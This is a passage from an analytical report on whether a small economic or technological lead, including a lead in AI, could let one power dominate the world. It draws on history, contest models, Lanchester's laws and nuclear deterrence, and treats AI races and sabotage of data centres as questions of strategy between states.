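Some statesmen in the threatened states saw the danger and called for an alliance against Qin from the 330s BC. But the other states responded to Qin's 51 wars with only eight alliances. Qin defeated or broke up five of them, and the other three defeated Qin but did not follow up their victories. The other six states also kept attacking one another, in 27 of the 95 wars. For much of the period Qin did not look like the main threat, because another state, Qi, was stronger until 288 BC.

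Qin also worked hard to divide its enemies. In 312 BC it faced an alliance of Chu and Qi, the two strongest states, and offered Chu 600 li of land (about 200 miles) to leave. Chu accepted but received only six li. It angrily attacked Qin and lost badly, and Qi did not help. In 247 BC an alliance under a general from the state of Wei drove Qin's army back to the Yellow River. Qin bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king dismissed him, the alliance dissolved, and no effective alliance against Qin formed again.

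By 257 BC Qin held about half of the territory in the system, and Hui judges that the other six states combined could no longer match it. This took 99 years, about the century in the claim. But if Qin began with about a seventh of the seven states' combined strength, it had to grow sixfold relative to the other six, or about 1.8 percent a year. Much of this gain came from seizing land and killing so many defeated soldiers that their states could not recover. An advantage of half a percent a year would have left Qin with only about a fifth of the total.

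France under Napoleon had some of the same strengths. The French Revolution had brought conscription, national taxation and promotion by merit, and France had perhaps 25 million people, more than all the Chinese states of Qin's time combined. Hui argues that France failed partly because these reforms came late and suddenly, which alarmed everyone at once. France also depended on allies. Qin raised 600,000 men for its campaign against Chu from its own population, whereas allies provided about half of the 600,000 men Napoleon sent against Russia in 1812. Because Napoleon needed defeated states as allies, he left them able to rebuild their armies and change sides, as Prussia and Austria did in 1813.

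European states balanced against Napoleon only intermittently. Austria, Prussia and Russia each spent years at peace or in alliance with France, and they did not all fight it alongside Britain at the same time until 1813. The political scientist John Vasquez argues that overexpansion, rather than balancing, defeated Napoleon. Hui replies that a state trying to rule all the others must eventually attack its allies and neutral states, so any such attempt involves some overexpansion. Britain could have contributed to Napoleon's defeat under either explanation, because he could not invade it and it had the credit to pay his enemies and tempt his allies.

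### Powers out of reach

In *Survival of the Weakest*, Levine and Modica (2022) built a formal model in which countries like Britain decide whether a hegemon emerges. Two societies share two units of land. If each holds one unit, there is a balance of power; if one holds both, it is a hegemon. Each society has either inclusive institutions, which favour merchants and other commercial groups, or extractive ones, which favour the military and raise more taxes for it. Levine and Modica assume that an extractive society usually beats an inclusive one.

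In each period one group may start a conflict. Under a balance of power this is an attempt at conquest, and under hegemony it is a revolt. Whether the group does so depends on a random shock to how attractive conflict looks. The probability that the shock is at least v is

P × e^(−σ(v + U))

for any v of −U or more, where P and U are constants and a high σ makes large shocks very rare. A conflict that needs only a slightly larger shock to start is then much less frequent. Suppose that a revolt against hegemony needs a shock larger by 3/σ than an attempt at conquest does, and that the two are equally likely to succeed. Revolts then break out about 20 times less often (e³ ≈ 20), and the system spends about 95 percent of its time under hegemony.

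The outcome also depends on outsiders, who can interfere with the two societies but are hard for them to attack. Levine and Modica assume that outsiders make hegemony harder to maintain and a balance of power easier. They find that, in the long run, weak outsiders lead to extractive hegemony and strong outsiders lead to a balance of power. The institutions of the states in that balance depend partly on military technology.

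They use this to explain why Europe stayed divided and China did not. England could intervene on the continent from behind the Channel, and Central Asian invaders kept India divided. In China, they argue, the Mongol conquests weakened the outsiders and allowed one large empire to form. Outside help has also often decided individual wars. In the last major battle of the American War of Independence, 8,000 French soldiers and a French fleet supported 11,000 Americans. When Napoleon marched on Moscow, the British general Wellington advanced in French-dominated Spain.

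The model mostly assumes the role of outsiders rather than proving it, and the historical cases are open to other readings. The groups in the model also consider only the current period, so none of them joins a coalition out of fear of what a growing leader will do later. But the model includes a condition that the claim leaves out, which is that a leader has to be able to reach all of its opponents. Nuclear weapons may now protect some of them as effectively as the Channel protected England.

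### War before the balance shifts

A country that fears a growing leader can also attack it early in a preventive war, which needs no coalition. War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so the rising power could offer its rival a generous settlement and promise to keep to it. But that may not be enough, because the rival knows that nothing will force the rising power to keep its promise once it is stronger (Robert Powell, *War as a Commitment Problem*, 2006).

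A simplified version of the argument shows how fast power has to shift. Suppose that two states dispute something worth 1 a year. The declining state would win a war with probability p₁ this year and p₂ next year, and war destroys a fraction c of the prize for good. All future years together are worth V today. The most the rising state can offer now is the whole of this year's prize, and from next year it will concede only what its rival could expect to get by fighting. The declining state therefore prefers war now if

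(p₁ − p₂)(1 − c)V > 1 − p₁(1 − c)

The left side is what it loses by waiting. The right side is how much better this year's best offer is than one year's worth of what it could expect from war.

If two powers are equal, p₁ is 0.5. This example sets c at 0.2 and V at 20, the value of V when the future is discounted by about 5 percent a year. If the rising state gains half a percent on its rival in a year and the odds of victory match the ratio of their strengths, p₂ is 0.49875. The left side is then 0.02 and the right side is 0.6. For the left side to reach 0.6, the shift would have to be 30 times as large, so the rising state would have to gain about 16 percent on its rival in a single year.

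A half-percent edge is therefore much too slow to cause preventive war by this route, because the two sides can adjust their bargain a little every year. A leader with such an edge could grow for decades without giving its rival a good moment to strike. But real governments are less calculating, and they respond more to sudden changes than to averages. In 1914 some German generals wanted war soon because Russia was due to complete a large expansion of its army by 1917.

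### The United States since 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States produced about a quarter of world output, and for most of the next three decades it accounted for more than a third of world military spending. Waltz expected other powers to balance against it, but no coalition formed.

William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that the American lead was too large for other states to balance against. A state that tried would have had to give up a great deal with little hope of success. Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks developed the argument in *World Out of Balance* (2008). An article in the *Special Issue "World Out of Balance"* (2011) of a Cambridge journal points out that the European Union, China and others could together easily have mustered enough economic power to balance the United States. The obstacle was getting them to act together.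 European countries cut their defence spending after the Cold War.

Michael Beckley, whose index of net power ranks the United States far above China, argues that geography also makes a coalition against the United States less likely. As Layne explains in the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Beckley's book *Unrivaled*, America's potential rivals are close to one another and an ocean away from the United States. They are more likely to fight their neighbours than to unite against a distant country, and many prefer to side with the United States. Levy and Thompson's findings also suggest that such a coalition is unlikely, since the United States is a sea power that trades with most of the world.

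Critics have attacked both the evidence and the conclusions. In the roundtable, Emma Ashford notes that Beckley's own figures show America's Asian allies to be capable of stopping China by themselves, and she questions why the United States should then have to contain China, as he recommends. Her point also suggests that balancing is working normally in Asia, but against China rather than the United States. In another roundtable, ISSF's *Roundtable 10-11*, Rosemary Kelanic worries that Brooks and Wohlforth base their forecast of Chinese power too much on the past and allow too little for abrupt change. When Brooks and Wohlforth argued again in 2023 that the world was still unipolar, *The End of the American Era* replied that the United States was the strongest country but that their own indicators no longer showed unipolarity.

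America's rivals have moved closer together. China and Russia declared a partnership with "no limits" in February 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine. Iran supplied Russia with drones, and North Korea signed a mutual defence treaty with Russia in 2024 and sent troops to fight Ukraine. Together, the four countries produce about three quarters as much as the United States at market exchange rates, and considerably more than it does after adjusting for their lower prices. But they are not a full alliance. When Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025, neither Russia nor China fought on Iran's side.

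The balance depends much more on America's allies. With them, the United States has over half of world output, and no coalition of the remaining countries could match it. If the allies became neutral, the four rivals together would already be close to matching the United States. Walt (2026) writes in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* that nobody should be surprised at how the world is reacting to Donald Trump's threats, including those to take Greenland from Denmark, a NATO ally. American power had not suddenly increased, so if allies are pulling away, it is because the United States has become more threatening. Europe's rearmament is weaker evidence that they are pulling away, since European governments are arming mainly against Russia and in case the United States does not protect them.

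A leading power can go a generation without facing a serious coalition, as the United States did after 1991, but this does not guarantee that it can get its way. Even with its rivals divided and most rich countries on its side, the United States could not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

### Could trailing AI projects combine?

Whether one AI project could pull ahead of all the others is the same question on a smaller scale. Kokotajlo describes a simple model in which each project makes discoveries and either publishes them or keeps them secret. Everyone can use the published discoveries, so the project with the most secrets has the most to work with, even if the others together make far more discoveries.

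Rivals could quickly overtake the leader by pooling their discoveries. Suppose the leader makes 12 secret discoveries a year and each of its rivals makes 10. Two rivals that share everything would have 20 a year between them, or 15 if half of each one's discoveries duplicate the other's.

Kokotajlo replies that research is hard to pool. He thinks AI progress comes largely from a few very talented people talking face to face, whereas the members of an ordinary trade embargo don't need to work that closely. He adds that a successful coalition is itself a project that might gain a decisive strategic advantage. That is true, but it doesn't show that the original leader would dominate.

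Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose views Kokotajlo was criticising, disagreed about what drives progress. He argued that if computing power, energy and data matter more than a few gifted individuals, the coalition could look like the ordinary world economy, in which companies sell technology to one another and reinvest the profits. A project that refused to sell would have less money for computers and would fall behind. To own more computing power than everyone else combined, it would need a large share of the world's spending, and by then it would resemble a group of states more than a company.

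Kokotajlo answered that a coalition as open as the world economy would leak, so the leader could use the coalition's discoveries while hiding its own. He also noted that the second to tenth strongest countries could together defeat the strongest, yet they seldom join forces to do so. He expected two or three blocs of nearly equal strength. Christiano accepted that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that faster progress would shorten the time this took. A government could also get around the funding problem by taxing the rest of the economy to pay for a secret project.

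AI companies have since earned money by selling access to their models while keeping the weights and many of the methods secret. Their need for enormous amounts of computing power supports Christiano's view of what drives progress. Trailing developers have also begun to combine their efforts loosely. When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, every other developer can build on them without joining an alliance or trusting anyone.

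### Threats of sabotage

Rivals that cannot catch up with an AI leader might try to slow it down. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would do this to any country that made a bid for dominance through AI. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would start with espionage and covert cyberattacks on the computers that train advanced models, and could go as far as bombing data centres. Expecting this, no state would make such a bid. The paper recommends that governments make the threat clearer and build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

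A coalition's main weakness is that it needs more than half of the rest of the world's resources to match a leader with 35 percent. Sabotage avoids this problem, because one capable rival may be enough to disrupt the leader's data centres. The rival would also have a stronger incentive to act than it would against ordinary growth. If a state expected its rival to gain far more than 16 percent in a year from AI, the condition for preventive war could easily hold.

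Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A state retaliates after an unmistakable nuclear attack, but a saboteur has to act when its rival has only trained a model. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold stressed how hard it would be to tell when a rival was getting close to superintelligence. A state that misread the signs could attack too late, or start a war over a project that was no threat.

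The damage might not last, either. The computer worm Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009. Iran replaced them and within a few years had many more. In AI, a delay of a year or so would matter more if a rival were only months behind, since it could catch up in that time. If the leader were several years ahead, the saboteur would have to keep succeeding, and each attack would give the leader another reason to hide its data centres or strike back.

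## Whether a larger economy wins wars

Even if rivals neither catch up with the leader nor combine against it, and nobody sabotages its progress, the leader still has to turn its larger economy into victory. Premise 5 is that it can. This is true in the weak sense that richer countries usually beat poorer ones, but the argument requires a much stronger version, in which a 65 percent lead is enough to crush a determined rival.

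### What a lead does to the odds

Economists often describe the link between resources and victory with a contest success function, which gives the first side's chance of winning as

R₁^m / (R₁^m + R₂^m)

Here R₁ and R₂ are the resources that the two sides commit to the fight, and m is how decisive those resources are. At m = 0 each side has an even chance of winning, and as m grows the side with more resources becomes more likely to win. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, treat m as a measure of noise, where a low m means that factors other than resources mostly decide the outcome.

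| Lead in resources | m = 0.7 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.005 (half a percent, once) | 50.1 percent | 50.1 percent | 50.2 percent | 50.5 percent |
| 1.16 (half a percent a year for 30 years) | 53 percent | 54 percent | 57 percent | 65 percent |
| 1.65 (half a percent a year for a century) | 59 percent | 62 percent | 73 percent | 88 percent |
| 10 | 83 percent | 91 percent | 99 percent | over 99.9 percent |

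A side's chance of winning depends heavily on m, which nobody knows well. The best estimate is about 0.7 for 315 battles in the European wars of the seventeenth century, based on the number of soldiers on each side. For 188 engagements of the Second World War it is about 3.4, which would give a side with a lead of 1.65 an 85 percent chance of winning. But the second estimate uses ratios of "combat power", which account for more than headcounts and so should predict better. Jia and colleagues explain that such estimates are rare and shaky because morale, intelligence and logistics all matter but are hard to measure, and because a side that sees itself losing may send more troops, so resources and outcomes affect each other.

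The formula also assumes that only the ratio of resources matters. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) sets out an alternative in which the absolute difference matters instead. This would support the claim that a small advantage grows into dominance, because the absolute gap between two growing economies widens even when their ratio stays the same. Hirshleifer thought the ratio suited idealised battles, with full information and nowhere to hide, and the difference suited messier ones. The seventeenth-century battles were messy, but the ratio still fit them better.

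Wars usually involve more than one battle, which helps the stronger side. If it has a 59 percent chance of winning each of nine independent battles, and the side that wins most of them wins the war, it has about a 71 percent chance of winning the war. Real battles are not independent, since an army that loses the first is weaker in the second, but greater resources probably still matter more in a long war than in a single battle.

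### Why the poorer side fights harder

The formula counts the resources that each side commits to fighting, and a poorer country can commit a larger share of what it has. *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) argues that this is why poorer contenders often gain ground on richer ones. They have more to gain from fighting and less to lose by neglecting production. The richer side pulls further ahead only if conflict is decisive enough.

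In the model, which Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, reproduces in code, each side divides its resources between producing and fighting. Fighting then determines how the two sides share everything they have produced. In the simplest case total income I is whatever the two sides do not spend on fighting, and the contest success function gives their shares, p₁ and p₂. Each side adds to its fighting effort F until another unit would cost it as much in lost production as it gains in share. That happens when

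F₁ = m·p₂·I and F₂ = m·p₁·I

Dividing one by the other gives F₁/F₂ = p₂/p₁. Since p₂/p₁ also equals (F₂/F₁)^m, F₁ must equal F₂. Both sides therefore commit the same amount to fighting, however unequal they are, and each ends up with half of the income.

If a leader has resources of 165, a rival has 100, and m is 1, each commits about 66 to the fighting. That is 40 percent of the leader's resources and 66 percent of the rival's. Because both commit the same amount, a lead that took a century to build gives the leader no advantage in the fighting.

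The result no longer holds once the rival cannot match the leader even by giving up all production. With m = 1 that happens when the lead exceeds 3, with m = 2 when it exceeds 2, and with m = 4 when it exceeds 1.5. At m = 4, a leader with 165 gets about 55 percent of the income against a rival that spends everything on fighting.

The Second World War roughly fits this pattern. In 1944 the United States spent a little over 40 percent of its national income on the war, and Japan spent about three quarters. Shaw argues that Japan could challenge a far richer country partly because it mobilised so heavily, with its people accepting severe deprivation at home. Japan still lost because the American economy was more than five times as large, which is consistent with the model. But with a lead of only 1.65, the poorer side can easily make up the difference if it cares enough, unless resources are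 very decisive.

### Lanchester's square law

The best theoretical case for a small edge comes from the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, who published a mathematical theory of combat in 1916. Suppose that two forces of sizes x and y shoot at each other, and every soldier can aim at any enemy. Each side then loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number shooting at it:

dx/dt = −b·y and dy/dt = −a·x

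where a and b are the effectiveness of each soldier on the first and second side. Multiplying the first equation by a·x and the second by b·y makes both right-hand sides equal to −ab·xy. So a·x·dx/dt always equals b·y·dy/dt, which means that a·x² − b·y² stays constant throughout the battle. The fighting strength of a force is therefore proportional to the square of its numbers. A larger force inflicts more losses, and it also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

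If the soldiers are equally good and the fight continues until one side has nobody left, the larger force ends with √(x₀² − y₀²) soldiers, where x₀ and y₀ are the starting numbers. A force of 100.5 that meets one of 100 destroys it and has 10 left, about 10 percent of its starting strength. A force 65 percent larger than its enemy keeps just over 79 percent of its soldiers.

In this model, the larger side is certain to win, even with only half a percent more soldiers. Hirshleifer points out that this amounts to a contest success function with an infinite m. Adding luck to individual shots makes the result less certain, but the luck averages out in large armies. By a rough calculation, 1,005 soldiers beat 1,000 only about 58 percent of the time, but 201,000 beat 200,000 more than 99 percent of the time. An army that wins with half a percent more soldiers still loses nine tenths of its soldiers,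 and the rest then have to face everyone else.

Skill can offset numbers, but the advantage in skill must be larger than the disadvantage in numbers. A force that is outnumbered 1.65 to one needs soldiers who are 2.7 times as effective to fight on equal terms. Lanchester's second law covers battles in which soldiers cannot concentrate their fire, because the enemy is hidden or the front is too narrow. Strength is then proportional to numbers rather than to their square. A force that is half a percent larger still wins but keeps only 0.5 percent of its soldiers, and one that is 65 percent larger keeps 39 percent.

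### Numbers and skill in real battles

The evidence for the square law is poor. The best-known success is a 1954 study by J. H. Engel, who reproduced American losses on Iwo Jima in 1945 very closely. But Engel had no daily figures for Japanese losses and had to infer them, and a model with two adjustable numbers can fit a single smooth curve quite easily. In 1962 Daniel Willard tested the theory on about 1,500 land battles fought between 1618 and 1905 and found that larger forces had far less of an advantage than the square law predicts. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes (2004) used daily records from both sides at Kursk and in the Ardennes. None of Lanchester's laws fitted either battle well, and none was consistently better than the others.

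One reason is that in most real battles, not every soldier can fire at every enemy. Armies hide, dig in, hold troops in reserve and retreat long before they are destroyed. In the seventeenth-century battles, a model based on troop numbers predicts the winner correctly only about two thirds of the time, even after accounting for whose army was fighting and in which war.

The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Military Power* (2004) that how an army uses its forces matters more than their size or how modern their weapons are. Since the First World War, firepower has been so deadly that troops who move in the open die, whatever their numbers. Armies survive it by dispersing, using cover, suppressing the enemy with artillery while they advance, and defending in depth. These methods are hard to learn, and many armies never master them. Biddle found that the standard measures of material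 strength predicted the winners of twentieth-century wars little better than chance.

Two of Biddle's cases illustrate this. In March 1918 German infantry broke through the British lines within days, although they had hardly any tanks and Germany's total forces on the Western Front were close in size to those of the Allies. In July 1944, in Operation Goodwood, three British armoured divisions attacked after one of the heaviest air bombardments of the war, with far more tanks than the Germans and complete control of the air. They attacked in a dense mass against a deep defence, and advanced only a few miles while losing several hundred tanks.

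Biddle chose cases in which his theory and its rivals predict different outcomes. This is a fair test, but it makes numerical superiority look less useful than it usually is. Britain replaced the tanks it lost at Goodwood within days. Germany lost both world wars even though it had the more skilful army for much of each.

Skill may also depend on wealth. In a study of battles summarised in The Wilson Quarterly (2010), Michael Beckley found that democracy and Western culture no longer explained military performance once he held income per person constant. Richer countries fight better, perhaps because their soldiers have more schooling and their armies can maintain complicated equipment. If so, a half-point edge from output per person would add to the leader's skill as well as its numbers, while one from immigration would add only to its numbers.

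### How well measures of power predict victory

Beckley's measure of net resources, GDP multiplied by GDP per person, predicts the winners of historical wars better than total output does. During the nineteenth-century Opium Wars, China had more than twice Britain's GDP and an army of 800,000 against a British force of 7,000, but Britain won easily. China needed most of its output to feed and govern its population, so Britain was far ahead in net resources.

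In Beckley's tests on the past two centuries, the side with more net resources won about 70 to 80 percent of wars and lesser disputes. Net resources predicted the winner modestly better than GDP or the Composite Index of National Capability. They also did better than the coin-toss accuracy Biddle reported, partly because Biddle judged cruder measures over a shorter period.

When two countries have equal populations, Beckley's measure squares the ratio of their outputs. A country with 1.65 times its rival's output therefore has a 73 percent chance of winning at m = 1, the same chance that output alone would give at m = 2. The rival would be foolish to start a war at those odds, but it would still have a 27 percent chance of winning one.

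Governments also differ in how much of their country's wealth they can put to use. In *The War Ledger* (1980), A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler found that they could better predict who would win a war by including a measure of this capacity, based on how much tax a government raises for its level of development. North Vietnam was poor but very good at extracting resources, while South Vietnam was bad at it and depended on American aid. Organski and Kugler also found that the losers of the two world wars returned to their earlier growth path within about two decades. Defeat therefore does not remove a rival for good unless the winner stays to occupy it.

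The historian Phillips O'Brien doubts that counting guns, ships and troops is much use. Such counts are "profoundly misleading", according to *Why War Still Surprises*, The Bulwark's review of his book on who wins wars. The reviewer adds that O'Brien is sceptical of predicting winners at all, although the book's subtitle promises to explain them. In 2021, for example, Russia's economy was about nine times the size of Ukraine's, close to the tenfold lead this report uses as a stand-in for dominance over one rival. Yet Russia failed to take Kyiv in 2022, and Ukraine was still fighting more than three years later. Western money and weapons explain much of this, though they arrived in quantity only after Ukraine had survived the first weeks.

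### Distance, defence and resolve

Armies lose strength as they travel, because they need ships, bases and guards for their supply lines. The economist Kenneth Boulding called this the loss-of-strength gradient in 1962. A lead of 1.65 to 1 disappears if the stronger side loses 40 percent of its strength on the way to the war. Distance also let the Soviet Union compete with a much richer rival. As Shaw notes, the United States had to maintain forces around the world, while Soviet conventional forces could seriously threaten only Western Europe.

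Defenders have an advantage too. A common rule of thumb is that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to take a prepared position. Attackers can concentrate their forces at one point, so they need not be three times as strong overall. If they did, a country that started level with its rival and gained half a percent on it each year would need about 220 years to become strong enough.

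Resolve may matter more than either. In Hirshleifer's version of the contest function, which is based on the difference between the two sides' efforts, a side can give up without losing everything. In one numerical example, a prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, and their efforts are equally effective. The second side does not fight, and the first takes 93 percent. In a war of conquest, the defender usually has more at stake, and a distant great power is often the one that gives up.

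In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), Ivan Arreguín-Toft looked at wars since 1800 in which one side was at least five times as strong as the other. The stronger side won about 70 percent of them, but fewer than half of those after 1950. In the contest success function, a 70 percent success rate with a fivefold lead implies an m of about 0.5. For the wars after 1950, m would be around zero.

These figures understate the value of strength because wars are a biased sample. A weak state that expects to lose badly will often concede without a fight, as Denmark nearly did in 1940, and lists of long wars leave out what strong states gain this way. Strong states also tend to lose only what they can do without. North Vietnam outlasted the United States in Vietnam but could never have threatened the US mainland.

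Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2025 that being much more powerful is not enough to subjugate even a weak country, citing the American failures in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, is a more extreme example but a weak one, since nobody has tried to conquer it and there is little to gain from doing so. Its few inhabitants have stone-age technology and have driven off every attempt at contact. Mateusz also draws a useful distinction between being able to win a war at great sacrifice and being able to impose one's values with only the sacrifices one's own citizens would accept, which is much closer to what dominance requires.

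A weaker state can exploit this by making victory not worth the losses. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) uses the term "critical deterrence" for the idea that military spending may reduce the risk of war by raising its expected cost. Conventional forces can do this to some extent, and nuclear weapons do it far more cheaply.

### Nuclear weapons

No country has ever conquered another that had nuclear weapons. North Korea's economy is less than one five-hundredth the size of America's, but the United States cannot safely invade it because a single North Korean warhead could kill hundreds of thousands of people in Seoul, Tokyo or perhaps Los Angeles.

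Resource ratios matter much less in this situation because a conqueror has to destroy or intercept essentially every warhead. The table shows the chance that at least one gets through. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that in 2025 North Korea had about 50 warheads, China about 600, and Russia about 1,700 deployed on missiles and at bomber bases.

| Warheads | If the attacker stops 99 percent | If it stops 99.9 percent | If it stops 99.99 percent |
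|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39 percent | 5 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 600 | 99.8 percent | 45 percent | 6 percent |
| 1,700 | over 99.9 percent | 82 percent | 16 percent |

The table oversimplifies by treating each warhead's outcome as independent of the others. One missed submarine could launch dozens of warheads, and one flaw in the command system could disable hundreds. But no plausible correction makes a 65 percent larger economy enough. A country with that lead can buy 65 percent more interceptors, but its rival can respond with more warheads and cheap decoys.

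Nuclear weapons do not deter every attack. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, although both defenders had nuclear weapons. A threat of nuclear war is hard to believe when the stakes are small, so the leading state could still take its rival's allies, markets or distant territories. A small arsenal also might not survive a first strike. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate missiles were making nuclear forces much easier to find and destroy. If they are right, a lead in these technologies threatens deterrence, and a larger economy may or may not provide that lead.

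### A lead of several decades

Some people think that a technological lead of about 25 years, roughly what the half-point edge yields in a century, is decisive. Kokotajlo imagines moving all of Germany from 1939 back to 1910 and guesses that it would stand about 400 Elo points above the rest of the world combined, which corresponds to a 90 percent chance of victory. Its opponents would have few if any aircraft or tanks and no way to detect its submarines.

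Such a Germany would soon have run short of supplies, however. In 1939 it had enough fuel for only a few months of intensive war and relied on imports that the world of 1910 could not have replaced. Romania, its main foreign supplier of oil during the war, produced less than a third as much in 1910 as in 1939. Factories captured in 1910 could not have made aviation fuel or parts for modern tanks. Still, Germany would have brought its own factories, including plants that made fuel from coal, and it conquered France in 1940 in only six weeks. It could probably have overrun much of Europe before running out of fuel. Conquering the United States would have been much harder, because German aircraft could not cross the ocean.

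Afghanistan is a real case close to Kokotajlo's. When the United States invaded in 2001, most of the heavy weapons in the country dated from the Soviet war of the 1980s, and many were of much older design. The Taliban government fell within about two months, but twenty years later the Taliban were back in power. The United States won the battles because its weapons were decades ahead, but it did not gain lasting control of the country.

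In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, used the Gulf War of 1991 to argue that a lead in AI would be decisive. By his account, Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and had prepared its defences. The American-led coalition had no clear advantage in numbers, but it had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, stealth and sensors. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's lead over Iraq.

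The Gulf War is strong evidence that technology can matter more than numbers, but Iraq was a much easier opponent than a great power would be. Its economy was perhaps a hundredth the size of America's, it had no ally willing to fight, and the coalition bombed it for more than five weeks before the ground war. Biddle concluded in 1996 that technology alone could not explain the result. Some US Marine units with older tanks suffered equally light losses. Iraqi troops had dug their tanks in badly and failed to post proper lookouts, and in computer simulations of one battle, correcting such mistakes raised American losses sharply. Advanced weapons did severe damage to an unskilled enemy but would have done much less to a skilled one.

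The coalition also stopped well short of Baghdad, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. When the United States overthrew him in 2003, the invasion took about three weeks, but the fighting that followed went on for years.

### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, so the analogy leaves out the main obstacle. Situational Awareness addresses this, claiming that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used. In its scenario, better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, millions or billions of tiny drones would sabotage the weapons in place, and automated factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

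No known law of physics rules out these methods, but each has to work almost perfectly the first time. Aschenbrenner's evidence on missile defence was Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies stopped 99 percent of about 300 drones and missiles, but more than half of those were slow drones. In June 2025 Iran fired over 500 ballistic missiles, and by Israeli accounts somewhat more than a tenth of those Israel tried to intercept got through. They carried conventional warheads and killed about 30 people, but nuclear warheads would have destroyed the country.

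Submarines are hard to find even though AI can extract a faint signal from heavy noise, because seawater absorbs light and radio waves within a short distance and the quietest submarines make little more noise than the sea around them. A search also requires building sensors and placing them across millions of square kilometres of ocean. Edward Geist of RAND argued in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI would help the hider as well as the seeker, by designing decoys and feeding false data to the other side's sensors.

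In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), a Foreign Affairs article, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani thought that nuclear deterrence would probably survive advances in AI, because each method of defeating it has practical limits and the other side can respond. But they warned that countries might build more weapons, or prepare to launch them sooner, merely because they feared that AI would make their forces vulnerable. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND were less willing to rule out a breakthrough. Their paper *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) listed the sudden appearance of a decisive "wonder weapon" first, without claiming that it was likely.

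The disagreement is largely about how much a superintelligence could achieve by thought alone. If it could disable a rival's command systems through hacking, a lead of months might be enough, and nobody can rule this out in advance. If it needs huge numbers of new sensors, drones and interceptors, factories have to produce them and armed forces have to test them. Rivals would probably notice and could add warheads, disperse their launchers or threaten to attack while they still could.

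The leader would also have to trust its own estimate. A system that stops 99.9 percent of warheads in simulations may do worse against an enemy that has hidden some of them or changed its procedures, and no government can rehearse a first strike on another country's entire arsenal. Against 600 warheads, a system that stops 99.9 percent leaves a 45 percent chance of losing at least one city, while one that stops 99.99 percent leaves a 6 percent chance. Mateusz considers it quite possible that an AI race would give neither side this certainty and would end in a standoff like the Cold War, with both sides better armed and neither daring to strike first.

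## Europe's overseas conquests as evidence for the claim

Nuclear weapons have protected weaker countries only since 1945. In earlier centuries, a modest military advantage may have given one part of the world control over most of the rest. Europe makes up about 8 percent of the world's land outside Antarctica. Europeans controlled about 35 percent of that land by 1800 and about 84 percent by 1914, counting Europe itself and former colonies such as the United States. This is the strongest historical case for the claim, because European weapons seem to have improved for centuries at rates close to half a percent a year.

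### A contest that kept improving weapons

In the year 900, western Europe was poorer and less advanced than the Middle East or southern China. Gunpowder weapons came from China, and armies throughout Eurasia used them with skill, but Europeans developed them furthest. The economic historian Philip Hoffman asked why in an earlier article, *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, and Hoffman (2015), *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, gives the full answer. His explanation is that European rulers were competing in what economists call a tournament, a contest in which competitors make enormous efforts to win a prize. Kings fought for glory, territory, trade and religion. They enjoyed most of the rewards while their subjects bore most of the burden, and between 1500 and 1790 no major western European monarch lost the throne through defeat in a foreign war.

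In Hoffman's model, two rulers decide whether to fight over a prize worth P. A ruler who fights pays a fixed cost b for having an army and a tax system at all. Each unit of resources also has a political cost, c₁ for one ruler and c₂ for the other, because taxes and conscription provoke resistance. A ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the resources that the two sides commit. If c₂ is the higher cost, both rulers fight only when

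P ≥ b(1 + c₂/c₁)²

and together they then spend P/(c₁ + c₂).

If two rulers have equal political costs, both will fight only if the prize is worth at least four times the fixed cost. If one ruler's political cost is double the other's, the prize must be worth at least nine times the fixed cost, or the ruler with the higher cost stays out and the other wins without a fight. War therefore requires well-matched rulers. Heavy spending also requires low political costs on both sides. For a prize worth 100, two rulers who each have a political cost of 1 spend a total of 50 units, while two who each have a cost of 4 spend a total of 12.5.

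Before about 1800, most military improvements came from experience in war. Hoffman compares this to drawing straws. Each unit of spending buys one draw, and the longest straw is the war's best innovation, which both rulers in the next war can build on. Existing knowledge limits how good an innovation can be, so an ancient technology such as mounted archery eventually stops improving.

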